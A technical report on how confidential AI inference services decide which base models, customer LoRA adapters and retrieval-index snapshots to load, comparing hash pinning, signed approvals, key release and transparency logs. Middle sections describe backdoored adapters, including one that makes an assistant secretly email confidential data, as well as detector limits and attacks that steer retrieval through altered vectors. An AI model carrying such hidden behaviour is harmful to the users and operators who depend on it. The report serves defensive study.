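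### Four ways to test an admission rule

The rules behave very differently when something goes wrong.

| Problem | Hash pinning | Signed approval | Key release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief has the signing key | The thief can't add an adapter | The thief can add adapters within the key's limits | The thief may be able to change which software gets the key |
| An old adapter has a known flaw | It can load until its hash leaves the list | It can load unless a minimum version or expiry date rules it out | It can load until the owner stops releasing its key |
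| A bad adapter is already in GPU memory | It stays until a restart | It stays until the loader acts on a revocation | It stays until a renewal lapses |
| Somebody makes a special adapter for one target | It can't load unless its hash was already on the list | It can load with a valid signature | It can load if its owner releases the key |

Suppose a thief copies the hospital's signing key and signs an adapter that gives dangerous dosing advice. Under signed approval, the loader will admit it. The customer and type conditions limit the harm, since the thief can't approve adapters for the other 999 customers or install a tool. Requiring a second signature from a key on a separate device would make this attack harder. Recovery is difficult because once the hospital withdraws the key, the loader should reject everything signed with it, including the genuine adapters, unless a trustworthy record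 shows which signatures came before the theft.

With hash pinning, the thief would have to attack the process for releasing the whole platform and get customers to accept a new reference value. With key release, a stolen signing key doesn't decrypt anything, but if the thief can use it to sign a new release policy, they can add their own software to the accepted measurements and obtain the adapter. WCM's pinned manifest blocks this because the broker won't accept a new manifest until somebody changes the pin.

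A key stolen from the hardware is worse, because the attacker could use it to forge evidence, receive the adapter's decryption key on an ordinary computer and keep a permanent copy. Pogorelec notes that a valid signature doesn't show whether it came from the authorized hardware or from an attacker who extracted the key.

Suppose version 5 of the hospital's adapter confused adult and child doses, and version 6 fixed the mistake. The signature on version 5 is still mathematically valid, so a signature check alone would let a hostile host load it again. Requiring a minimum version prevents this.

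Hash pinning also has a rollback problem. Removing version 5 from the hash list produces a new platform configuration, but if the host still has the old one, it can restart the VM from it. Customers' verifiers have to stop accepting the old configuration's reference value, or they will approve a machine that can still load version 5.

Key release handles this case best if the hospital encrypts each version with a different key. Its broker can then stop releasing the key for version 5, and the host can't undo that by restarting a VM. If all versions shared a key, the host could substitute the old file and the broker would still release the key to decrypt it.

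Admission rules control loading, so withdrawing an approval doesn't remove an adapter that is already running in GPU memory. The loader has to stop new requests from using the adapter, end requests already using it, and delete every copy. If it deleted only the GPU copy, a server like S-LoRA would reload the adapter from main memory for the next request that used it. The loader should also delete cached intermediate results that the adapter helped produce, and record the removal in the event log.

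A service that relies only on pinned hashes would have to restart, which is thorough but interrupts all 1,000 customers. With signed approval, the loader can check a revocation list, a signed list of approvals that are no longer valid. The host may deliver this list, and a hostile host could withhold it, so the loader must treat a list that is too old as a failure.

Meta publishes a new revocation list every three hours, and the signature on each list is valid for 24 hours. Its clients require a valid list before they trust the service. So a host that withheld new lists could probably keep a withdrawn artifact in use for up to a day. That delay may be acceptable for many flaws, but it is too long for an adapter that gives patients the wrong doses.

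With key release, the hospital can withdraw the adapter by refusing the next renewal. If renewals are due every ten minutes, the adapter should stop within ten minutes. For all 1,000 adapters, that would mean 100 renewals a minute, a modest load. But only the owner can withdraw an adapter this way, so the operator needs its own revocation list to stop a customer who loads something harmful on purpose.

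Suppose somebody wants the hospital's assistant to give one patient, a well-known politician, different advice. A dishonest employee could sign an adapter that does this and still meets every condition in the table. The loader would admit it and log it accurately. Key release wouldn't prevent this if the same employee controlled the key service.

Hash pinning makes this harder because the special adapter would have to be on the list before launch. The operator could start a separate VM with a different list and send only the politician's requests there, but a client that accepts only the usual reference value would refuse to connect.

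An operator can also make it harder to single anyone out. Meta sends requests through an outside relay that hides the user's network address, so Meta can't direct a particular person to a particular machine. The example service has to know that a request comes from the hospital to choose the right adapter, but it doesn't need to know which patient sent it. The policy could also allow the hospital only one adapter version at a time, so a special adapter would have to replace the ordinary one for everybody.

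### What a public log adds

A public append-only log makes secret approvals much harder. The operator publishes the hash of each approved artifact in a list that anyone can read, and nobody can remove or change an entry without being noticed. The loader requires both a valid signature and proof that the artifact's hash is in the log.

Many of these logs use Merkle trees. If every approved change got an entry, the example service would add 48,000 entries a year, and proving that a particular adapter was among them would take 16 hashes, or 512 bytes. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

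A thief with the hospital's signing key would now have to publish an entry for the malicious adapter in the log before using it. If the hospital checks the log automatically, it can raise an alarm about any entry it didn't make. The loader could also wait an hour after an entry is published before admitting the adapter, which would give the hospital time to object. The same delay would hold up an emergency correction, so the policy might let two signatures override it.

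The log helps only if somebody checks it. Its operator could also show the hospital one version and the loader another. Independent observers can catch this by comparing the roots they have received. Public entries raise the same privacy problem as a shared event log, and publishing only hashes that include a random number works here too.

Tinfoil (2025) records its software versions on a public transparency log. Meta uses a log run by an outside company, Cloudflare, and applies it to models as well as programs. The log is a simple numbered list without a Merkle tree. In Meta's service, an artifact is valid only if:

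- it belongs to a trusted namespace, the section of the log for its type and service
- it hasn't expired
- it has a valid proof that it is in the log
- the verifier has a valid revocation list
- the artifact isn't on that list

The namespaces prevent an approval for one kind of artifact from working for another, and each has its own expiry period. Approvals last for months for models and weeks for the basic VM images. A measured program called the package loader checks each package as the VM initializes. Because Meta's AMD machines lack runtime registers, a program in the VM adds the proofs for these packages to the attestation evidence.

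Meta has committed to releasing the logged programs to researchers, but it keeps its models and system prompts (standing instructions to the model) private and logs only their hashes. Outsiders can therefore see that Meta has approved a new model but can't examine it.

Even a log of programs that researchers can inspect doesn't show that the programs behave well. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, showed this with two small servers that processed photographs. One kept nothing, while the other secretly saved about 48 KB of data from which they could reconstruct a 64-by-64-pixel copy of the photograph almost perfectly. They put both programs' measurements in a simulated log. The client accepted both servers, and the 27 photographs returned by one were byte-for-byte identical to those returned by the other.

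The client rejected the second program when its log entry was removed, so the checks were working. The client could also detect that the two measurements differed, but its policy accepted any logged program. Pinning the first program's hash would have made the client refuse the second, but that would have helped only if somebody had already inspected the first program and found it safe.

### How Apple's Private Cloud Compute admits models

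Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or other Apple device. It combines signatures with a public log. Apple introduced PCC in 2024 on servers it built itself, and announced in June 2026 that it would also run on Google Cloud.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets out the original design. A server can run only code that Apple has signed and approved for that machine. Model files get the same integrity protection as the operating system's disk. Apple publishes the measurements of all the code in an append-only log, and a user's device sends its request only to servers whose measurements match a logged release. Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of logging it. According to *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can use Apple's tools to list the releases and check that the log is consistent.

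The software arrives in cryptexes, signed bundles of code and data that the server mounts as it boots. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), by the security company Sentry, explains that a start-up program downloads and installs these bundles, then restarts the system's services. Sentry also reported a flaw in that program that let an attacker write files with full privileges. Husain and Nguyen refer to cryptexes that contain no code, which would be a natural way to deliver a model.

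On Google Cloud, Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) uses Intel TDX, NVIDIA's confidential GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that Apple devices will still trust only software that Apple has approved. Apple also keeps an append-only record of the Google hardware in PCC. For components that could leak user data if compromised, Apple requires evidence from at least two independent manufacturers. A separate confidential VM holds the keys for decrypting requests. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) adds that Google and Apple developed an open-source version of the host software so that outsiders can inspect it.

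Apple's announcement is less clear about models. Apple promises to publish all binaries (programs in the form that computers run), but the announcement gives no procedure for admitting model files on Google's machines. Apple said it would provide more technical detail in a later update to its security guide. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' published documents, lists a chapter in the revised guide on "cloud-distributed assets" that manage a server's behavior between restarts. The chapter's summary doesn't mention models. Apple probably approves model files on Google Cloud much as it does on its own servers, but this is an inference from its control over the software.

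Outsiders have had trouble checking PCC's models even on Apple's own hardware. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) found that researchers couldn't rebuild the published programs from source and had no open access to the models. The team had to reverse-engineer Apple's client software to send their own test questions. They reported that the same model answered from December 2025 to early March 2026, despite news in January of a new model. A public log of model hashes would have let them confirm directly that the model hadn't changed.

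PCC is a useful precedent for logging and for preventing targeted attacks, but its admission rule won't work unchanged for the example service. Apple supplies everything that PCC runs, and its original requirements rule out loading additional software into a running server if that would widen privileged access. The example service has 1,000 customers who supply their own artifacts and expect to update them at any time.

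### Combining the rules

The example service could use a different rule for each kind of addition. The operator could pin the base model, the tokenizer and the list of permitted signers in the attestation quote. Each customer could then approve its own adapters with signed statements that expire after 30 days, and the loader could require a public log entry for each. The average artifact changes once a month, so the 30-day limit would add little work.

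The hospital could also encrypt its adapter and require a renewal from its own key service every ten minutes. This would let it withdraw a dangerous version quickly, but a network fault lasting more than ten minutes would take its assistant offline. During an outage, showing an error message would be safer than falling back to the base model, which the hospital never approved for giving patients medical answers.

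## Who can vouch for a customer's adapter or fine-tuned model

If the hospital signs its own adapters, the loader can confirm that somebody with the hospital's key approved a particular set of bytes. Patients and auditors may take the signature to mean that the hospital also trained the adapter, tested it properly and had the right to use the training data. An approval policy needs to keep these claims separate because different people can vouch for them.

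### Five claims and who can support them

Suppose St Mary's hires a contractor to train version 7 of its adapter. An approval of version 7 could mean any of the following:

- St Mary's supplied it.
- Nobody has altered it since St Mary's signed it.
- It came from training Llama 3.1 8B on a stated dataset.
- It reached a stated score on a stated test.
- St Mary's may use it, and other customers may not.

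Any of these can be true while the others are false. If the contractor trained on Llama 3 by mistake, the hospital's signature is still valid and the bytes are still intact.

| Claim | Customer | Service operator | Base-model developer | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied it | Signs with its own key | Knows which account uploaded it | Usually can't say | Can't say without checking identities |
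| Unaltered | Signs the manifest's hash | Compares the loaded bytes with that hash | Can publish hashes of the base model only | Can say which hash it tested |
| Derived from | Can describe the training, but needs a record to prove it | Can prove it if the training ran on its own attested machines | Can identify the base model | Can check training records or compare weights |
| Behavior in tests | Can run tests, but wants a good result | Can run the same tests on every customer's adapter | Can supply its own safety tests | Can run tests that the customer hasn't seen |
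| Who may use it | Can grant rights to its own data and weights | Can enforce a restriction | Can license the base model | Can't grant rights |

The hospital takes responsibility for the adapter by signing it, but the contractor probably knows more about the training, so the contractor should sign its own statement about the base model and the dataset. An evaluator's statement should include the manifest's hash, because a score measured at a scale of 2 doesn't apply at a scale of 20 or to a quantized copy.

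Permission to use an adapter is partly a legal matter. The loader can stop other customers from using version 7, but it can't determine whether patients consented to the use of their records in training.

Each endorser can sign a statement that makes one claim about one manifest. The approval policy can then require a combination of these statements, such as the hospital's signature plus an evaluator's test result.

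### What a small adapter can hide

Red Hat showed in September 2026 why test results need such care. Its engineers loaded a 35 MB adapter onto a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, set up as an assistant in a drug-research laboratory. When a prompt contained confidential research data, the model emailed the data to an outside address and then gave an ordinary, helpful answer. The email tool was a dummy that only wrote to a file. The base model never did this, and the adapted model behaved normally when the user asked a public question or wanted to email a colleague.

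Those results come from four prompts, two with confidential data and two without. They show that the attack is possible but not how reliably it works. Training took about six minutes on one desktop GPU and used 270 examples, 130 of which taught the hidden behavior.

The demonstration reproduces an experiment from Kaplan's *The Mole in the Model* (2026), which puts the number of examples at about 200. The difference hardly matters, since both numbers are tiny. Kaplan concludes that the practical defense is to watch what a model does, and his company sells software for doing that. His claim that provenance "can only tell you who shipped it, not what it does" is better supported.

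*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) measured the effect more carefully. The adapters turned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model into a security filter that labels prompts as harmless or malicious. An adapter trained on 546 ordinary examples and 25 poisoned ones labeled all 60 malicious test prompts harmless when they began with a chosen citation of an internet standard. On ordinary test prompts its accuracy was 95.7%, the same as that of an adapter trained without the poisoned examples, so a buyer could not have told the two apart by testing their accuracy on such prompts.

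Similar backdoors work in other models. Mada, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, used LoRA to make five open-weight models insert malicious code into specific software projects while otherwise behaving normally. Further safety training may not remove such backdoors either. Kaplan points to a 2024 experiment by Anthropic in which models kept a hidden tendency to write exploitable code after several kinds of safety training.

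Adapters can also weaken a model's safety training without any trigger in the prompt. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) describes adapters that cause unsafe behavior only in a particular combination. Meta's safety tests of Llama 3.1 8B therefore can't replace tests of the adapted model.

### How well detectors work

Published results on detecting backdoors from an adapter's weights conflict. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) calculated 20 statistics from each adapter and trained a simple classifier on them. The classifier told backdoored adapters from clean ones with 100% accuracy on unseen adapters for three model families. The method is attractive because it doesn't run the model and so doesn't need the trigger.

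Lelle also separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly by their weights on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the detector scored a randomly chosen poisoned adapter above a randomly chosen clean one only 65% of the time (an AUC of 0.65), compared with 50% for guessing. At that size, random differences between training runs were much larger than the effect of the poison. The detection threshold also depended on the adapter's rank. A threshold set for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

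The two methods cover different parts of the model, which may matter more than their scores. Lelle traced the backdoor mainly to the feed-forward layers, but Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues take their statistics from the attention layers. If an attacker adapted only the feed-forward layers, the attention-based detector would presumably have nothing to measure.

Detecting poisoned adapters by running the model seems to transfer better. Lelle put short phrases in front of test prompts and looked for ones that changed the answers. The same thresholds worked on the larger Qwen model and on a small Llama model. When none of the phrases resembled the trigger, the detector still caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters with no false alarms. It did worse against a longer trigger made of common English words, and one of its two statistics failed entirely on that trigger.

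*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tested whether a language model could detect backdoors in full fine-tunes and adapters of a model with 270 million parameters. The backdoor made the smaller model write code that sent web requests to the wrong host. The language model read a one-page summary of the weight changes and a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes but none of 48 backdoored adapters. Those adapters changed only attention layers, and half of the summary covered a feed-forward layer that hadn't changed.

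The same reviewer then read a different page, which listed the tokens each adapter made more likely on six example tasks. The reviewer flagged 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters and 1 of the 48 clean ones. Producing the page took six passes through the base model and six through the adapted version.

The brief was essential because a customer may want its code to use a new host, which makes the redirect intentional. When the brief included this request, the reviewer flagged only 1 of the 47 full fine-tunes. A customer should therefore supply a signed description of what its adapter is meant to change, because an evaluator can't otherwise distinguish an unusual request from an attack.

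The example service receives about 1,000 new adapter versions a month. Suppose one of them contained a backdoor and the operator ran the output comparison on all of them. In Bulut's tests, the comparison flagged 41 of 48 backdoored adapters and 1 of 48 clean ones. At those rates, it would have an 85% chance of flagging the bad adapter and would also flag about 21 of the 999 clean ones. An operator could review 22 adapters by hand, so the check would be worth running. A pass would still be weak evidence that an adapter is clean, because Bulut didn't test an attacker who knew the method, and rates measured on one small model may not hold for Llama 3.1 8B.

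It may also be impossible in principle to detect every backdoor. Kaplan cites a theoretical result that some machine-learning models can carry backdoors that cannot be detected even with full access to the weights, though nobody yet knows how far it applies to language models.

### Attested training and test results

An evaluator can ask for proof of how an adapter was made instead of examining the finished adapter. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) runs the training inside a confidential VM connected to a confidential GPU. When training ends, the hardware signs a record containing hashes of the base model, tokenizer, dataset, training settings and finished model. A similar record for a test contains hashes of the model, tokenizer, test questions and score. Anyone who later receives the adapter can check its hash against both records.

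Large datasets complicate this because they stay on a disk that the host controls, and training reads them in random order. If the VM hashed the dataset beforehand, the host could change it before the training program read it. PAL\*M therefore hashes each example as the program reads it and multiplies the results:

M = h(d₁ || 1) × h(d₂ || 2) × … × h(dₙ || n) mod q

Here dᵢ is the example at position i, h turns it into a number, and q is a large prime. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the program can read the examples in random order. Including the position prevents the host from swapping two examples undetected. The method works only if the program reads every example exactly once.

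The measurements add little running time. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on about 52,000 examples took 268.8 minutes with them and 268.3 minutes without. When the data stayed on disk, the overhead was 1.4%. Attesting a standard multiple-choice exam added 2.5%, or 11.2% (about a minute) with the questions on disk. All runs used the same confidential VM, so these figures exclude the overhead of confidential computing itself.

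The records depend on the processor and GPU working as their makers claim. Chantasantitam and colleagues verified the protocol with Tamarin, but they exclude physical attacks and side channels (leaks through signals such as timing or power use). Someone also has to read the training program, since the hardware can only report the program's hash.

A record like this would settle most arguments about what the hospital's adapter was derived from. It would show immediately whether the contractor had used Llama 3. It would also prevent the hospital from inventing a test score.

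But a hash doesn't reveal what a dataset contains. If the contractor had added 25 poisoned examples, the hardware would still have recorded the dataset's hash correctly. An outside evaluator could read the dataset under a confidentiality agreement before signing its hash, and might notice the poisoned examples.

A true score can also mislead, because the contractor could train on the test questions, or train twenty adapters and submit the one that happened to score best. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that verifiers issue random challenges that expire, to limit a similar problem, the cherry-picking of individual answers. For test scores, it would help more if the evaluator chose the questions only after the contractor had recorded the adapter's hash.

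### Proving that a change has a permitted form

PAL\*M requires special hardware during training. Shang and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks*, offer a proof that the owner can produce on an ordinary machine after training. It shows that a fine-tuned model differs from a known base only in ways that a policy permits. The policy can limit the size of the change, its rank or the number of weights it affects. The proof is zero-knowledge, so a verifier learns that the change meets the policy but nothing else about the weights.

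For a limit on rank, let Δ be the fine-tuned matrix minus the base matrix. The owner treats its entries as the coefficients of a polynomial:

P(x, y) = Σ Δᵢⱼ xⁱ yʲ

If Δ has a rank of at most r, the polynomial splits into r products:

P(x, y) = f₁(x)g₁(y) + … + fᵣ(x)gᵣ(y)

The owner first makes cryptographic commitments to both matrices and to every f and g, which keep them hidden but prevent the owner from changing them later. The verifier then picks a random point (x, y). The owner gives the values at that point, with proofs that they match the commitments, and the verifier checks that the two sides are equal. If the real rank were higher than claimed, the two sides would be equal at only a tiny fraction of points, so a cheating owner would almost certainly fail.

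For a 7-billion-parameter model, one GPU took 8.2 minutes to produce the complete proof. The proof was 3.8 MB, and a verifier could check it in about a third of a second. The low-rank version needs public parameters from a trusted set-up, because anyone who kept the secret values used to generate them could forge proofs.

The version that limits the size of a change looks less dependable. The owner computes sums of all the weight changes with random plus and minus signs and proves that none exceeds a threshold. To avoid rejecting honest updates, Shang and Chen's formula sets the threshold at more than six times the permitted size for the error rate they report. By that formula, an update 10% over the permitted size could easily pass, but they report that such updates almost always fail.

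An ordinary adapter doesn't need a rank proof because the loader can read its dimensions directly. If A has 16 rows and B has 16 columns, their product can't have a rank above 16. The proof is more useful for a merged model whose owner won't show the weights to an auditor. Rounding the merged weights to 16 bits would usually break the exact low-rank pattern, so the owner would probably have to make the proof before rounding.

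Shang and Chen acknowledge that their proofs don't cover how a model behaves. They argue that a strict policy should still make attacks harder, because backdoors usually require larger or higher-rank changes than normal fine-tuning does. Lelle's experiments give this argument little support. With 25 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked every time at rank 16, the median rank of public adapters, and 53% of the time at rank 8.

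### Inferring ancestry from the weights

Sometimes nobody kept a record of the training. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, try to establish from the models alone whether one came from the other. They construct a third model to represent what fine-tuning changed:

θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C

The weights θ_P and θ_C belong to the supposed parent and child, and θ₀ is the parent's starting point. All three models answer the same questions. A small network, trained on pairs of models whose relationship is known, then checks whether the answers of the child and the starting model together account for the parent's.

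Among fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B from Hugging Face, the test recognized 97% of true parents and wrongly accepted 2% of false ones. Similarity falls with each generation. For one family of image classifiers, similarity scores peaked at 0.83–0.88 for parents, 0.54–0.57 for grandparents, and 0.39–0.45 for great-grandparents. Most unrelated models scored below 0.2.

The test needs θ₀, which is a serious obstacle here. The starting weights of Llama 3.1 8B weren't available, so Shang, Li and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B itself as θ₀ and its first fine-tuned versions as the parents. Their result therefore doesn't show that the test could confirm descent from Llama 3.1 8B, which is what the hospital wants to claim.

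Lineage tests seem better suited to resolving disputes than to deciding what to admit. If a company suspects that a customer uploaded a stolen copy of its model, an investigator with access to both sets of weights could check without the customer's cooperation. For a new adapter, an attested training record shows its origin more precisely.

### An adapter with a rare trigger

Suppose a dishonest employee of the contractor poisons version 7 so that it recommends the wrong dose whenever a certain phrase appears. The adapter passes every evaluation, and the hospital signs it in good faith. The table shows what each kind of evidence would show about this adapter, and about two adapters that look harmless separately but behave badly together.

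| Evidence | One adapter with a rare trigger | Two adapters that misbehave together |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's signature | Valid | Valid for both |
| Attested fine-tuning | Accurate record of training on poisoned data | Accurate record for each |
| Attested evaluation | Genuine good score | Genuine good score for each alone |
| Low-rank proof | Passes | Passes for each |
| Lineage test | Correct parent | Correct parent for each |

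The adapter would still be dangerous even though every statement about version 7 was true. More testing of the same kind wouldn't help much. If the phrase turns up in one request in a million, a test with 10,000 randomly chosen prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. If the employee invented the phrase, the chance is practically zero.

Checks other than test scores are the most likely to catch the employee. An evaluator might notice the poisoned examples in the dataset, or the output comparison that Bulut used might reveal that the adapter favors odd doses even without the phrase. Once someone discovers the poisoning, the training record would become useful because the operator could search for the dataset's hash and find every other adapter trained on it.

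### Two approved adapters that misbehave together

*LoRango* (2026) reports on pairs of adapters for image generators. Each adapter looked useful and harmless alone, but loading both triggered an attack without any special prompt. The attack succeeded 97.9% of the time on one version of Stable Diffusion and 98.7% on another, compared with 2.8% to 4.6% when only one adapter was loaded. *Colluding LoRA* describes the same kind of problem in language models.

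*LoRATK* found that a bad adapter can also keep its backdoor when an operator merges it with good ones. This is easier to deal with than a colluding pair, because an evaluator could in principle find the fault by testing the bad adapter alone, while a colluding pair may show no fault until somebody tests both together.

Sharing a GPU batch doesn't create this danger, because the hospital's adapter and a bank's adapter never act on the same prompt. The danger arises when the server applies two adapters to one request:

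y = W₀x + s₁B₁A₁x + s₂B₂A₂x

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two scales. Neither approval covers this sum, which is in effect a new model. The same problem arises if a customer merges one adapter into the base weights and then loads another on top. The base-model hash in the manifest catches that case, because the merged model's hash won't match the one the second adapter requires.

The simplest rule is to allow one adapter per request. A customer who needs two could submit the combination as a separate artifact, with a manifest listing both hashes, both scales and a test result for the pair. Chantasantitam and colleagues needed eight minutes to run a multiple-choice exam on Llama 3.1 8B. At that rate, one GPU could test all 45 pairs of a customer's ten adapters in six hours, but it would need about seven and a half years to test all 499,500 pairs of the service's 1,000 adapters. The operator should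 therefore refuse combinations by default and test only those that customers request.

### Approval for one customer or for everyone

If a law firm supplies an adapter for its own staff alone, the operator needs to know only that the firm supplied it, that the bytes are intact and that no other customer's requests can reach it.

The supplier may still be the victim. The firm could have bought the adapter from a contractor or trained it on poisoned data, as the hospital did. An output comparison that needs little compute, run before loading, would protect both the firm and the operator, and the firm could still accept the risk after seeing the result.

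An adapter in a shared catalog needs much more vetting than one used only by the customer who supplied it. Its users didn't choose the training data, can't question the supplier and may never have heard of them. A backdoor would also reach all of these users at once, which makes the catalog a more attractive target. The operator should require an attested training record, a test by an evaluator whom the supplier didn't pick, and the rights holders' permission for others to use the adapter. Someone also needs the authority to withdraw the adapter for everybody.

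The hospital falls between these cases because it is the only customer using its adapter, but thousands of patients may read the answers. Its approval should apply only to its own requests, and the behavioral evidence should be close to what a shared catalog would require. If the hospital later offers the adapter to other hospitals, the old approval shouldn't carry over, because the tests covered only St Mary's patients and prompts.

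Existing platforms mostly check where an adapter came from and how the server is configured. For its OpenShift AI platform, Red Hat recommends keeping adapters in a private registry, pinning each to its hash and loading only approved ones when the server starts. It also offers rules that block servers with runtime loading turned on. This approach is sound for a company with a few adapters, but the example service would have to restart 33 times a day for its adapters alone.

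Red Hat leaves behavioral tests to the customer's own release process. It advises including prompts that should cause no tool calls and prompts that contain confidential-looking content, since accuracy on the intended task isn't a security test. Those prompts would probably have exposed the drug-laboratory adapter, which reacted to ordinary confidential data. They would be much less likely to expose a trigger like the one in Lelle's security filter, for which the attacker could choose almost any phrase.

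China already has a form of outside evaluation. Kaplan describes a filing system in which developers give regulators lists of blocked keywords and a set of test questions, and the regulators test the model before its release. The supplier therefore doesn't choose the evaluator, although it can prepare for the questions it supplied.

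## Approving versions of a retrieval index

St Mary's can spend a day testing an adapter because it will then use it for about a month. Its retrieval index is harder to approve because staff add, correct and withdraw documents all day. An index that somebody finished testing at noon may be out of date by one o'clock.

### How retrieval supplies passages to a model

A retrieval system splits its documents in advance into chunks, each a few sentences or paragraphs long. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of perhaps 1,000 numbers that represents its meaning. Chunks with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When a patient asks a question, the same embedding model turns it into a vector. The search program finds the few chunks whose vectors make the smallest angles with the question's vector, and the service puts their text into the prompt.

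Comparing a question with all the vectors in an index of 10 million chunks would be slow, so most vector databases search approximately. Many use a graph that links each vector to some of its neighbors. The search starts at a fixed point and keeps moving to the linked vectors closest to the question. A different graph can give different results, as Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues (2026) note in their paper on *Atlas*, a system for proving such searches correct. An operator could therefore hide a document from every search by removing the links that lead to it, even while leaving the document in the index.

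### What a snapshot has to identify

An index snapshot is a fixed, numbered version of the index and its source documents. A list of file hashes would omit much of what determines which passages the system retrieves for a patient's question.

| Item | What the snapshot records | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Hash and version of every source file | Somebody edits a dosing table |
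| Chunking rules | Chunk length, overlap and program version | A chunk ends just before "not for children" |
| Embeddings | The stored vectors, in the form the database uses | A chunk comes up for the wrong questions |
| Embedding model | Hashes of its weights and tokenizer | Questions and chunks get vectors that don't match |
| Search structure | Links, starting point and search settings | A document becomes unreachable |
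| Access rules | Who may see each document | A patient sees a passage from a staff file |
| Deletions | Identifiers of withdrawn documents | An outdated guideline comes back |

One Merkle root can cover most of these items. *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a basic design in which each leaf is a hash of an item's identifier, links and vector. In this design, the data's owner signs the root together with the starting point of the search. The hospital would need to add each chunk's text and access rules to its leaf.

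A deletion has to remove the text's embedding as well as the text. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) cites research showing that an attacker can largely reconstruct a text from its embedding.

### An index that changes every hour

With exact pinning, every version of the index would need a new reference value and a restart of the VM. An index that changes hourly goes through about 720 versions a month, while the average adapter goes through one. If all 1,000 customers' indexes changed that often, the service would need a new reference value every 3.6 seconds, but a restart takes about three minutes.

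Nobody could examine 24 complete versions a day either. The hospital can examine the changes, though, which is an advantage over adapters, whose weights nobody can read. A new snapshot may differ in three documents, and a pharmacist can read those in a few minutes. (A tool that searches the live web has no fixed index, so nobody can approve a snapshot of it.)

### Signing each snapshot

The hospital could sign a short statement for each version. For version 4,812, the statement might contain:

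- the version number, 4,812
- the Merkle root of version 4,812
- the previous root, from version 4,811
- an expiry time of 15:00, two hours after signing

If the host changes one character of a document, the loader computes a different Merkle root and rejects the snapshot. To detect rollback, the loader also refuses any version number lower than the highest it has accepted. After a restart, it has to get the current minimum version from the hospital, as it does for adapters.

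The previous root links the versions in a chain. Suppose a thief with the hospital's key signs a false version 4,812 and the loader accepts it. The genuine version 4,813 will include the root of the genuine 4,812 as its previous root. This won't match the root the loader has, so the loader can raise an alarm.

A withheld update is harder to detect. If the host never delivers version 4,813, the loader still has a genuine snapshot with a valid signature, and nothing in it shows that a newer one exists. The expiry time limits the delay, since the loader must stop using version 4,812 at 15:00. This requires a clock that the host can't set back. The hospital must also sign a new statement every two hours, even when no document has changed, because otherwise the loader couldn't distinguish a period without changes from a withheld update.

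To detect the missing update before 15:00, the loader needs another source of information. It could send the hospital a random challenge and ask for the current version number, or check a public log. *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a vector database that publishes a new Merkle commitment after every update, but relies on signed bulletins or transparency logs to establish which commitment is current.

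Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested similar rules on "knowledge packs", signed updates for devices that answer questions offline. Each pack lists the chunks to add, replace or delete, and has a sequence number and a link to its parent. One key is enough to add a chunk, but replacing or deleting existing text requires signatures from several editors. That seems right for a hospital, since deleting a warning can hurt a patient as much as adding a false sentence. The researchers constructed 12 structural attacks, and the checks rejected all of them.

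### Vectors that don't match their text

A valid signature on a snapshot doesn't show that its vectors came from its text. An attacker inside the publishing process could change just a few vectors so that a particular question retrieves an irrelevant chunk. A pharmacist who read all the documents wouldn't notice the change, because the text would still be correct.

A verifier can recompute the vectors and compare them with those in the index, but they may not match exactly because different computers add long lists of numbers in different orders and round differently. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found tiny differences between types of processor. With a common 8-bit method, a text's vector changed noticeably depending on which other texts were in the same batch. The verifier therefore has to tolerate some difference, which an attacker can exploit.

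Suppose the question's vector makes an angle θ_g with the right chunk and a larger angle θ_c with the nearest wrong one. If the verifier accepts any vector within an angle α of the one it computed, the attacker can turn the wrong chunk's vector toward the question by α. The wrong chunk then ranks first whenever

θ_c − θ_g < α

The gap on the left is usually small. On a standard set of questions, its median was 5.2° for one embedding model and 7.4° for another. With a tolerance of 2.6°, an attacker who knew the exact question could take first place for 25% and 17% of the questions whose right passage had ranked first. An attacker who knew only other questions about the same passage succeeded for 4.5% and 2.3%. The 8-bit method needed a tolerance of about 25°, which exposed nearly every question to an attacker who knew the exact question.

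Feretzakis and Papaspyridis also measured the effect on answers, using a 3-billion-parameter model on a Raspberry Pi. They added a note saying the collection didn't contain the requested information and gave it a vector within the 25° tolerance of its real one. Correct answers fell from 75% to 39%, and refusals rose from 13% to 50%. With the 2.6° tolerance, the note reached the prompt for only 2% of questions and hardly affected the answers.

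Compression makes the comparison even weaker. Vector databases often store a short code in place of each vector, and one popular method, product quantization, can shift a vector by up to 40°. In an index of 57,638 documents compressed this way, an attacker altered 60 codes, and all of them passed a check that allowed for the compression error. The attacker's document ranked first for a quarter of the target questions. A better check, which caught all 60, is for the verifier to compute each code from the text, compare it with the stored code, and then keep the code it computed.

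### Approving the program that builds the index

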